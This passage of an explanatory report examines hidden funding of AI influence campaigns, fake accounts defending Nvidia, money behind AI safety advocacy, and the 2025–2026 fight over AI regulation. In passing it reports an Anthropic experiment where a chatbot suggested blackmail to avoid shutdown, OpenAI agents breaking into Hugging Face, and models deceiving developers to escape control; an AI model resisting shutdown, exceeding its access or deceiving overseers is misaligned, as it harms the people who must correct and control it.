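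Dowdell connected the tracking address to Urban Legend in several ways. In 2022 WIRED identified another domain that the firm used for its campaigns, and links from that domain were already passing through mycreator.studio in 2021. One creator who confirmed a contract with Urban Legend had used such links. Many of the newer links ended at addresses that listed "urban_legend" as the source of the visit, and none listed only a different source. An archived copy of the firm's software from December 2023 contained its agreement with creators, which promised them fees for "conversions", such as a click, a sign-up or a donation. One person who had shared more than 100 tracked links invited followers to become paid influencers and gave them a referral link to the firm.

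This evidence makes it very likely that Urban Legend ran the campaigns and that most of the creators could earn money from them. It does not show how much any creator received for a particular post, so Dowdell wrote that the creators had "likely" been paid. Urban Legend declined to comment.

Paying creators per click also lets a client influence the message without writing a script, because it gives creators a reason to make their posts as alarming or exciting as possible. A creator who already supported chip sales might write a stronger post than he otherwise would, though nobody has compared these creators' paid and unpaid posts.

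### The articles behind the links

Several of the promoted articles also appear to have been advertising. Trending Politics, a conservative site, had filed four of its five articles in the campaigns under "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Another site, Lyceum, launched in June 2026, and every unsigned policy editorial it published in its first two months was part of an Urban Legend campaign.

Upward News published the clearest example involving Nvidia, an article with no byline titled "Trump's latest move to ensure American AI dominance" that praised the sale of H200 chips to China. Urban Legend created its first link to the article within two and a half hours of publication. Upward News sells what it calls "native editorial advertisements", so the article may have been one. If it was, the same hidden client could have persuaded a reader twice, first through a creator's post that looked like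 a personal recommendation and then through an article that looked like independent journalism. None of the three sites answered Dowdell's questions.

News sites buy traffic, so a more ordinary explanation for some of the links could be that publishers hired Urban Legend just to bring readers to their articles. That would explain why the articles were promoted soon after publication, but it wouldn't explain very well why so many of them were unsigned or filed as sponsored.

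Dowdell found at least two dozen campaigns about AI. Most articles attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke" or defended the administration's line on China and chips. Several helped Nvidia by promoting its letter on open-weight AI (models that anyone can download), an interview with Huang, or its sales to China. Three took a cautious or pro-safety position. The tracking evidence covers more than 8,000 posts, most of them unrelated to AI, so Urban Legend was evidently selling its service to many clients with different aims.

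That variety makes it harder to infer who paid for the Nvidia campaigns. Nvidia is an obvious candidate, but so are investors in the company and AI industry groups that wanted to support Trump's policy. One post openly named Build American AI, and some campaigns were connected to Innovation Council Action. The codes in the links identify the creator and the campaign but not the client, and no published contract or invoice identifies the client either.

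Coverage of the investigation was somewhat less cautious. The headline of Udinmwen (2026), *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export*, presented the payments as fact. The article's summary also described more than 80 influencers as pushing Nvidia's exports to China, but Dowdell's figure covers all of the AI campaigns, including those unrelated to Nvidia. The summary gave their reach as 14 million followers. Like Madson's follower count, that figure overstates how many people saw any one post, especially since these accounts probably share many followers.

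### The fake accounts

A third set of posts came from apparently fake accounts. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, by Johnston, describes more than 400 accounts on X, Bluesky and Reddit that posed as ordinary users, including day traders, a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist. Starting in November 2025, they posted thousands of times about Nvidia and AI, mostly opposing export controls. They also played down chip smuggling and attacked Anthropic's views on safety.

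The accounts could be identified partly by their repetitive posts. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that US intelligence believed Huang had had an affair with a Chinese spy, a business executive who might have gathered information and pushed for chip exports. Dozens of the accounts quickly defended Huang. Six of them said in nearly the same words that Huang had already stated in May that Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips were not going to China. Another account had sent a congresswoman the same reply three times in eight minutes.

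X listed about 80% of the accounts as American but warned that the location might be inaccurate for nearly all of those, which suggests that the operators were disguising their connections. Many real people do that for privacy, so the warning would mean little for one account, but it is hard to explain for more than 300 that also shared opinions and phrases. The network also promoted unrelated causes, including the Rapid Support Forces, a side in Sudan's civil war that the United States has accused of genocide. An American fan of Nvidia's stock would be unlikely to have strong views on both subjects, but a network working for paying clients could easily promote both. Johnston traced this one to an Israeli influence operation that says it has gone out of business.

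Nvidia told The Midas Project that it had recently become aware of the accounts and was trying to identify their source, but had not yet succeeded. If that is true, Nvidia did not knowingly hire them, and the published evidence does not contradict this. No client has been identified. An investor or a customer in China could have paid for the posts. A contractor working for one of Nvidia's allies might also have bought them without telling anyone, which is similar to the explanation Leading the Future gave for Acutus.

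The accounts seem to have aimed at a small audience. Their most frequent target was Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official at the Council on Foreign Relations and a leading advocate of export controls. Together, dozens of them replied to him more than 100 times in about a year. They also insulted members of Congress from both parties, calling the House committee on China "Peabrains" and Senator Elizabeth Warren "pure evil". Roughly two replies a week would not drown out an expert, and no legislator is known to have changed position because of them. But a congressional aide reading the replies to a post might have overestimated how many Americans wanted chip sales to China.

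All three investigations come from The Midas Project, which campaigns for more scrutiny of AI companies, so it matters that outsiders can check its work. The posts were public, and Dowdell published the data on Urban Legend's links. He also reported the three pro-safety articles, which an investigator who only wanted to embarrass the industry might have left out.

The three campaigns shared themes with Nvidia's open lobbying. The company had portrayed Republican limits on exports as a left-wing project, and the posts against Mast's bill did the same. It had also attacked "doomers", as did some of the creators who used Urban Legend's links. These similarities would be expected if Nvidia had paid for the campaigns, but it had made the arguments in public, so any Nvidia supporter or investor, or any rival of Anthropic, could have borrowed them.

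### Huang before Congress

The report about Huang's alleged relationship led him to resign in November 2026. The senior Democrats on two congressional tax committees then opened an inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. The board reinstated Huang within two weeks, and in early December he and Teter answered questions from House members investigating whether Nvidia's chips had reached China illegally.

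According to The Wall Street Journal's *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang’s Marathon Interview With Lawmakers* (2026), Huang was largely evasive and often replied "I don't know", though his answers showed how close he was to the White House. Lawmakers said afterwards that he had described Teter as the person with whom "the buck stopped" (ABC News' *Nvidia general counsel faces questions from lawmakers about export controls* (2026)). After Teter's interview on December 2, a Republican chairman said the lawyer had contradicted Huang (CBS News' *Nvidia lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang in interview, GOP chairman says* (2026)). The House later released the transcript of Huang's interview, and CBS News' *House lawmakers release Jensen Huang transcript from interview with Nvidia CEO* (2026) reported that the members who had questioned him were not satisfied.

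On December 3, 2025, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang met privately with Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee to discuss export controls on AI chips. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's top Democrat, objected to the closed meeting and called for him to testify in public.

Gallego's question raises the possibility of a hidden influence on Nvidia itself. But even if the suspicion about the executive is correct, Nvidia would probably have lobbied for Chinese sales anyway, because it had a very large commercial interest in them. Its executives had also been making their case openly. The suspicion would matter more if someone could show that Huang asked for something that served China but not Nvidia.

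Huang apologised at the hearing for falling short of the company's standards and said he now believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Newsweek reported that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

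The inquiries have so far dealt mainly with smuggling, Huang's conduct and Nvidia's relations with the administration. Congressional committees, unlike reporters, can also demand contracts and invoices from a company such as Urban Legend. Those records would show who paid for its campaigns about chips.

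## The money behind AI safety advocacy

Nvidia blamed "A.I. doomers" for attempts to limit its exports. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes a November 2025 post on X in which David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion to make Americans distrust AI. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict rules for advanced AI or a halt to its development. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to four donors with links to effective altruism: Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, early Skype developer Jaan Tallinn, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fund made grants before FTX collapsed.

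The charge deserves more attention than its name suggests, because policymakers can mistake sources with the same funders for independent ones. A senator's aide might read a think tank's report on dangerous AI, see a news story about it, ask a colleague who knows the subject and then take a call from a campaign group. The same few donors could have paid for the report, the reporter's salary, the colleague's fellowship and the campaign. Companies benefit from the same mistake when charities they fund comment on regulations.

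### Checking the billion dollars

Weiss-Blatt's total is credible. Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million in 2021, according to Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for Tallinn, had raised $152 million by 2025, according to the same site. Those two sums come to about $818 million. They exclude Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which manages the giving of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and which Weiss-Blatt considers "by far" the largest donor.

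Weiss-Blatt was counting money for efforts to study or reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, but Sacks called it "propaganda money". The grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* give some idea of the difference. The fund recommended $34.33 million that year, all from Tallinn, though about $9.7 million depended on recipients finding matching donations. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a breakdown by a reader of the list, puts AI's share at 86%.

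Four recipients mainly try to influence the public, the press or legislators. They are the AI Policy Institute ($1.635 million), the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism ($783,000), the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm ($772,000) and Encode ($516,000). Together they account for 11% of the round. The share rises to about 25% if it includes three groups that combine research with public warnings: the AI Futures Project, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Palisade Research. Most of the rest went to technical research, training, forecasting and work on biological threats. One year of one donor's grants can't establish how all four donors spent their money, but it suggests that Sacks exaggerated spending on persuasion several times over.

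He also overstated how closely the donors work together. Open Philanthropy's records list only $626,000 in grants to the Future of Life Institute between 2017 and 2020, about 0.1% of Buterin's gift, though critics often describe the institute as part of Open Philanthropy's network.

The published records are also incomplete. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists two anonymous cryptocurrency investors among the largest donors, each having given at least $500,000. Three of the 12 people who advised Tallinn on the 2025 grants also chose to stay anonymous. The named advisers included two of MIRI's leaders and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who disputes that China is racing to build AGI. However, a different panel recommended almost all of MIRI's $1.6 million. Such overlaps support the critics' view that the field is small and its members often fund and assess one another.

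Sacks cited polling as evidence that the money had changed public opinion: 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for that gap to measure the effect of American philanthropy.

Americans' fears about AI are a better test. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* cites research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, which found that the public ranked extinction last among its worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. Seismic had no obvious reason to play down its own cause. If the donors paid to make people afraid of extinction, they had little success. They may still have added to a more general distrust of AI, because some of the people they fund also write about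 deepfakes, cheating and chatbots that encourage self-harm.

### Fellows in Congress

The critics have a better case about elite institutions, where the donors concentrated for about a decade. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) cites a 2023 Politico report that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which had funded fellows working on AI in Democratic Senate offices.

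A fellow in a Senate office can have more influence than a registered lobbyist because the fellow may help write hearing questions or advise on a bill. The senator presumably knows who pays the fellow, but a constituent reading the bill probably doesn't. The fellowships are therefore harder for outsiders to see than Nvidia's reported lobbying, even if nobody conceals anything.

The published accounts don't identify any clause that a Horizon fellow wrote or any senator whose position changed. Eric Schmidt's commission left much clearer evidence of its influence. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks and benefits of AI, but a nonpartisan fellowship could still give one view of AI an advantage in both parties' offices.

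### Reporters' salaries

The Tarbell Center, launched in 2022, pays early-career journalists to spend several months covering AI in established newsrooms. Time, Bloomberg, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times have taken fellows. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

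In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. The nonprofits in the story included the Future of Life Institute, which helps fund Tarbell. Tani reported that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, not about the reporting itself. NBC then quietly added a disclosure.

OpenAI was right that the connection should have been disclosed. Readers had as much reason to know about it as readers of a Lexington Institute report had to know about its grant from American Edge. But the omission didn't make the story wrong, and unlike the staff of The Block, NBC's editors had known where the money came from.

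Tarbell names its donors on its website and gives a range for some of the amounts. The Washington Examiner found that the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had each given between $100,000 and $1 million. Tax filings would not have shown the institute's gift, because its most recent one covered 2023 and the gift came later.

Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, says the organization "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company told Tani that the newsrooms' own editors supervised the fellows. Coefficient Giving also says it has no part in coverage decisions. None of the critics has identified a story that a donor ordered or changed.

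The Washington Examiner's main evidence is that safety and regulation were among the 2025 fellows' most frequent subjects. This evidence would be more informative with a count of what other AI reporters at the same outlets covered, because chatbots that harm children and data centres that use too much energy are big stories for all of them. Tani also found that some fellows had written positively about AI and some had broken stories critical of Anthropic.

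The money can still affect coverage even if nobody gives instructions. NBC laid off many employees in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow, whose salary was paid from outside, started work. A newsroom that loses reporters on other subjects but gains one on AI will publish more about AI, and donors who worry about AI can expect much of that coverage to be critical. Semafor, where Tani works, also had a fellow but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing the fellow's work.

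Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Transformer as one of Tarbell's projects. Transformer has published many of the findings about Leading the Future and Build American AI, so donors who favour AI regulation are helping to pay for scrutiny of opponents of regulation. But Transformer has also produced the most damaging reports about the safety movement's political money.

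### Paid creators

By early 2026, some safety groups were trying to reach the public directly. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects through a digital media accelerator that planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, provided that 60% of their output in that time dealt with AI's effects on society.

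ControlAI, a British nonprofit, could reach far more people by paying for access to other people's audiences than through its own YouTube channel. All the videos on its channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. An episode it sponsored of SciShow, Hank Green's YouTube science channel, drew 1.8 million.

Green told the newspaper that he wanted viewers to hear a range of opinions on AI. His own was that "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He is therefore unlikely to have been speaking for ControlAI, but ControlAI still paid for access to an audience that trusted someone skeptical of its message.

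ControlAI's sponsorship of SciShow could be traced to a named group, unlike the posts by Build American AI's creators. It is less clear how the projects backed by the Future of Life Institute were labelled, or how many named the institute on screen. US law probably didn't require them to.

Build American AI offered paid creators a script, while Frame set its fellows a quota of posts about AI and let them choose what to say, including about jobs. A quota can still change what an audience sees, particularly when a creator who used to review romance novels starts posting mostly about AI.

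Creators also have their own reasons to exaggerate. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, described one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper. It then drew 10 million views.

### Public First Action

The safety movement most resembles the industry it opposes in its election spending. Public First Action is a dark-money group led by former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. It has ties to three super PACs: Defending Our Values, for Republicans; Jobs and Democracy, for Democrats; and Public First, which is bipartisan.

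Anthropic (2026) announced in February that it was giving the group $20 million. Reporters assumed the money would go into campaigns, and Bloomberg Government ran the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Two months later, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the donation complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors.

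While it was useful to them, Anthropic and Public First Action had left uncorrected the mistaken belief that Anthropic's first gift could be spent on elections. Politicians who thought a rich AI company would defend them had less reason to fear Leading the Future, and other donors had more reason to give. When it gave another $20 million in July, Anthropic (2026) said openly that neither gift could be used to influence a federal, state or local election.

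The condition limits Anthropic's money more than it limits the group. A 501(c)(4) can't make politics its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that it must spend less than half its money on politics. If such a group spends $20 million from other donors, it can put just under $10 million of that into elections. If a company then adds $20 million restricted to public education, the group's total spending doubles and the limit rises to just under $20 million, so almost all of the other donors' money can go into elections.

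Education can also come close to campaigning. Transformer describes a Public First Action advertisement that said New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked voters to call him about AI safeguards. The advertisement didn't tell anyone how to vote, so the tax authorities might not count it as political.

Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reported in April that the super PACs had received at least $5.5 million from the nonprofit. Since Anthropic's gift couldn't be used for this, the money must have come from other donors, whom the public can't identify. By the end of June the nonprofit had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and only $20 million of that came from Anthropic.

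Some people gave to the super PACs directly, so their names are public. The April filings list six individuals, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and another researcher there. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the most, $500,000. He told Transformer that using a nonprofit to keep other donors anonymous "seems pretty standard".

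Not disclosing donors is standard, but critics of dark money object to it, and Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. A voter who tried to trace the money behind Public First's advertisements would often have got no further than the nonprofit. Leading the Future was more transparent, because its super PAC named its donors and its affiliated dark-money group wasn't its main means of influencing elections.

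Anthropic's leaders and staff can also spend on elections themselves. In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million to one of the network's super PACs. Anthropic also set up AnthroPAC, a committee to which employees can each give up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Amodei's gift raises the same question of principle as Greg Brockman's much larger one to Leading the Future, although the difference in size matters for influence.

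Public First's side did not have the most money in this contest. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* reports that Meta put $110 million into its own super PACs, including $45 million to fight state AI laws.

### What Anthropic could gain

In its February announcement, Anthropic wrote that the policies it supported were not for its own benefit, because they would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". That is true of some of them. In July it called for independent evaluation of the most powerful models, civil penalties and a way for governments to slow or block a dangerous release. A government with that power could stop Anthropic from selling its best product. Campaign Legal Center puts Anthropic's value at close to $1 trillion, so its owners would have a lot to lose. But a company risks little by endorsing a strict law until the law has a serious chance of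 passing.

The denial is much less convincing on exports, since the tighter controls Anthropic wants would hold back its Chinese competitors. Anthropic also wants action against distillation attacks, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. Stopping these attacks would directly protect Anthropic's product. Both policies may well be good for national security too, but a company that stands to gain from them should disclose its interest.

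Safety rules could also give Anthropic a cost advantage, because a company that already tests its models for dangerous abilities would pay less to comply with a testing law than a rival that doesn't. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile by a conservative watchdog, reports a related argument from the institute's critics, who say that its proposed limits on open-source models would protect the largest companies from start-ups. Anthropic's answer is that transparency rules should cover only the developers of the most powerful models. That would exempt most start-ups, but not one trying to catch up with Anthropic.

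Anthropic framed this programme in terms of the AI race as well. The February announcement promised policies that would "keep America ahead in the AI race", and Stewart spoke of keeping advanced technology away from "adversaries like China". Readers of the announcement could take Anthropic's interests into account, but viewers of a Public First Action advertisement might not have known that Anthropic had helped fund the group.

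### Who funds The Midas Project

The Midas Project, whose publication Model Republic traced Acutus, Urban Legend's links and the fake accounts that defended Nvidia, began on a small budget. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, wrote in a 2024 funding appeal that it had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants. Most of its money had come from individuals, and its largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He said some foundations had found such adversarial work too risky to support. The group doesn't appear in the fund's published list for 2025.

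*The Midas Project* says on its fundraising page that it takes no direct corporate contributions from the industries it monitors and no money from those companies' leaders. That policy doesn't exclude investors. Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was an early investor in Anthropic, whose main rival has been Model Republic's most frequent target. A $31,000 grant gives little reason to suspect that an investor steered the work, but it predates those investigations, so it isn't evidence of who paid for them.

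OpenAI sent subpoenas to Encode and The Midas Project during its legal dispute with Elon Musk. Johnston said the one to The Midas Project demanded the group's communications with journalists. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI executive Jason Kwon said the demand to Encode was meant to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. It is fair for OpenAI to want to know this, but a small nonprofit could reasonably see a subpoena from the company as a threat.

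Model Republic could have made such suspicions easier to answer by disclosing its funders. Johnston's article on Acutus criticised the site for hiding who ran it but did not say who funded Model Republic, and a reader asked in the comments for a funding statement. Johnston also had a personal stake, since he wrote in the same article that an anonymous account had been attacking him.

Outsiders can check the code and links behind the main findings, so none of this makes them unreliable. Readers should be more careful with the steps that depend on Johnston's judgement, such as how closely he ties Leading the Future to OpenAI. Funding and sympathy are more likely to affect which campaigns Model Republic investigates than what it finds in their code. Its articles can't show that industry groups hide their money more often than safety groups do, because nobody has searched the safety groups' creators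 and contractors as persistently.

### Donors with no product to sell

The safety groups' best reply to Sacks is that their donors don't make money when governments regulate AI. Coefficient Giving has no product that a safety law would protect, whereas Philip Morris sold cigarettes and Nvidia sells chips. No one has produced internal documents like the tobacco companies' suggesting that the donors don't believe their own warnings. In 2023, Moskovitz signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, correctly told Roytburg that the agreement of some wealthy people "isn't an argument against" taking a risk seriously.

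The reply would be stronger if the donors had no stake in AI companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. They could gain if rules favoured the company, but they also stand to lose if governments slow the whole industry. Both were worried about AI before Anthropic existed.

The link between AI wealth and AI safety funding could become much larger. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their stock market listings. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny. This matters for groups such as Redwood Research, which received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI brought in Redwood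 as an outside investigator after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and such investigators are useful only if their funding leaves them free to embarrass the company.

Sacks feared that this money would make advocates too hostile to AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who criticises the company's safety practices, has the opposite worry. He told the Inquirer that advocates were not raising the alarm to help the labs, but many risked being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them badly. The clearest test would be a bill that Anthropic opposed and that safety groups with no ties to its investors supported. If groups funded by those investors stayed silent, his worry would look justified.

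## What happened to AI law and public opinion

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules, although President Trump, senior Republicans and much of the AI industry had wanted one for more than a year. They often argued that state rules would help China win the AI race. This argument had more success in the White House than in Congress or with the public.

### Safety rules as a national handicap

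In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri calls the belief behind the race argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its adherents think the first country to build the most advanced AI will gain a decisive advantage, so each month gained matters more to national security than any harm a safety rule could prevent. On this view, a testing requirement helps the rival country. Officials in China can reason the same way about the United States, which gives each government a motive to drop its own safeguards before the other does.

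Abiri asks whether deregulation would make a country safer even if the race is real. He argues that it would only if the country's lead lasted, safety rules slowed developers considerably, and the benefits of being ahead outweighed the dangers of having fewer safeguards.

Abiri doubts that an American lead would last. He also argues that clear rules can speed companies up by removing uncertainty, and that environmental standards helped to create electric car makers such as Tesla and BYD. Much of the research he cites on this point concerns environmental regulation. It is good evidence that rules need not seriously harm an industry, but studies of emissions limits can't be used to estimate how long a safety audit would delay an AI model. The delay depends on the rule, since publishing a safety plan might take a few weeks of staff time, while waiting for a government licence could take months.

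Abiri's argument about danger depends less on such estimates. With fewer safeguards, criminals and hostile states could more easily use AI for hacking or biological weapons, and a company would be more likely to release a system nobody could control. Those dangers threaten the leading country as well as its rivals, so even someone who cares only about American security has a reason to want safety rules.

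In the first big dispute over AI safety rules, many politicians who want to beat China defended the states' power to make them. If Abiri is right that the Regulation Sacrifice is a dominant way of thinking among governments and companies, one would expect these politicians to generally oppose such rules.

### The ten-year ban

The tax and spending bill that the House passed on May 22, 2025 included a 450-word section on AI. For 10 years, it would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law that restricted AI, while exempting laws that made AI easier to use. Some members had not noticed it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, wrote afterwards that she would have voted against the bill if she had known about the section, according to a Poynter fact-check (2025). In June the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a version that would instead have denied states their share of a $42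 billion federal broadband programme if they refused to suspend their AI laws.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs that committee, said on television that a "50-state patchwork" would "cause America to lose the AI race to China". Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-chaired the House task force on AI, called a large collection of state laws "the fastest way to secure Chinese dominance of AI". Their complaint about the patchwork was reasonable, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had said in May that it was hard to work out how to comply with 50 sets of rules. But differing state laws can be a nuisance to American developers without causing them to lose their lead.

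Members of both parties opposed the ban. According to Poynter, 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states signed a letter against it, warning that it would wipe out laws on consumer transparency, health care and the rights of artists. The national association of state attorneys general and a group of about 140 organisations also objected.

The Republican opponents matter most for Abiri's claim. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a letter in which Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other Republican governors endorsed "President Trump's vision of American AI dominance" but refused to give up their power to protect citizens. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, had just helped pass a law protecting children from AI and did not want Congress to undo it. These politicians accepted the race framing but did not think it required them to give up regulation.

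Republicans had enough seats to pass the bill without Democratic votes, but Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson broke with their party over the ban. Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws. The compromise collapsed after Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and others complained to Blackburn's office. Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, then proposed deleting the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so on July 1, 2025.

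The opposition was much smaller than that margin suggests. Mark Beall, a lobbyist for AI safeguards who followed the negotiations, told Woolf that everyone had realised "the votes weren't there". Supporters of the ban, including Cruz, then voted to remove it because they had already lost. The collapse of the five-year version is better evidence of their weak position.

### From an executive order to narrower bills

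In December 2025 Trump used an executive order to attempt part of what the Senate had refused. He presented state regulation as an obstacle to winning a race against America's adversaries and ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome, much as Cruz's committee had proposed. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order's effect depends on how judges rule and how many state legislators back down to avoid a lawsuit. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

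Obernolte tried a different approach in June 2026, when he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined preemption with federal safety rules (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the largest developers twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A developer that failed to report a hazard could have faced a $1 million penalty.

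The draft bill's aud requirements and its suspension of state laws both drew opposition. The industry group NetChoice objected that the "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Public Citizen, quoted by Gizmodo, called the draft "disastrous" because it would suspend state laws before any federal safeguards existed. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal safety framework yet proposed for the most advanced models, but thought its preemption so sweeping that it would do more harm than good.

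The sponsors then scaled back their proposal. Under the next version, the FRONTIER Act, federal rules would override only new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for the most advanced models, and states could still regulate how people use AI, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains. The Alliance for a Better Future cited American leadership in supporting this safety bill, praising it for protecting Americans while "preserving America's leadership in AI" (Capitol Releases).

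According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trahan had revised the bill again by December 2026 so that it no longer overrode stronger state laws. Obernolte had not put his name to the new version. In 18 months, the leading proposals in Congress had gone from stopping nearly all state regulation for a decade to leaving stronger state laws in place.

### The laws that passed and the bills still pending

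California and New York passed safety laws for advanced AI during this dispute. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Its author, Scott Wiener, then introduced SB 53, which focused on requiring developers to disclose their safety practices and protecting employees who report dangers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both left out some of SB 1047's most disputed provisions, such as liability for developers. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

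These laws are evidence that the race argument had not made safety rules politically impossible. But they required less of companies than SB 1047 would have, and the race argument may have helped to weaken them. Ordinary lobbying over costs and lawsuits could explain the difference just as well. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found signs of agreement that developers should write and publish safety plans, even as the federal government was fighting state rules. Companies can accept such a requirement fairly easily because it takes them little time.

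A federal law might have been stronger than the state laws on some points. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the June draft with the two state laws. Unlike the state laws, the draft counted some dangerous events as safety incidents even if nobody was harmed. However, it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control.

The bills before Congress in December 2026 would go much further than either state has. Hashim and colleagues compare three of them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

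- The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to others. Officials could also limit how quickly a company's models gain new abilities.

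That last power conflicts with the race argument because it is meant to let the government slow American companies down. Legislators' response to it could therefore show whether warnings about China still influence them when a bill would actually affect those companies' speed. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into force, and it had only one Republican sponsor. None of the three bills had become law.

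### What polls asked, and what people answered

Support for AI regulation looked overwhelming in some polls and much weaker in others, partly because pollsters asked about different choices. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll whose published results name neither a pollster nor a sponsor, asked voters to choose between safety and innovation. Napolitan News Service's *39% Say AI is Good for America* (2026) asked voters to choose between light regulation and strict rules that might help China. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked how much American leadership matters without mentioning regulation. In the AP-NORC survey, people rated several goals separately rather than choosing between them (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

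| Survey | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
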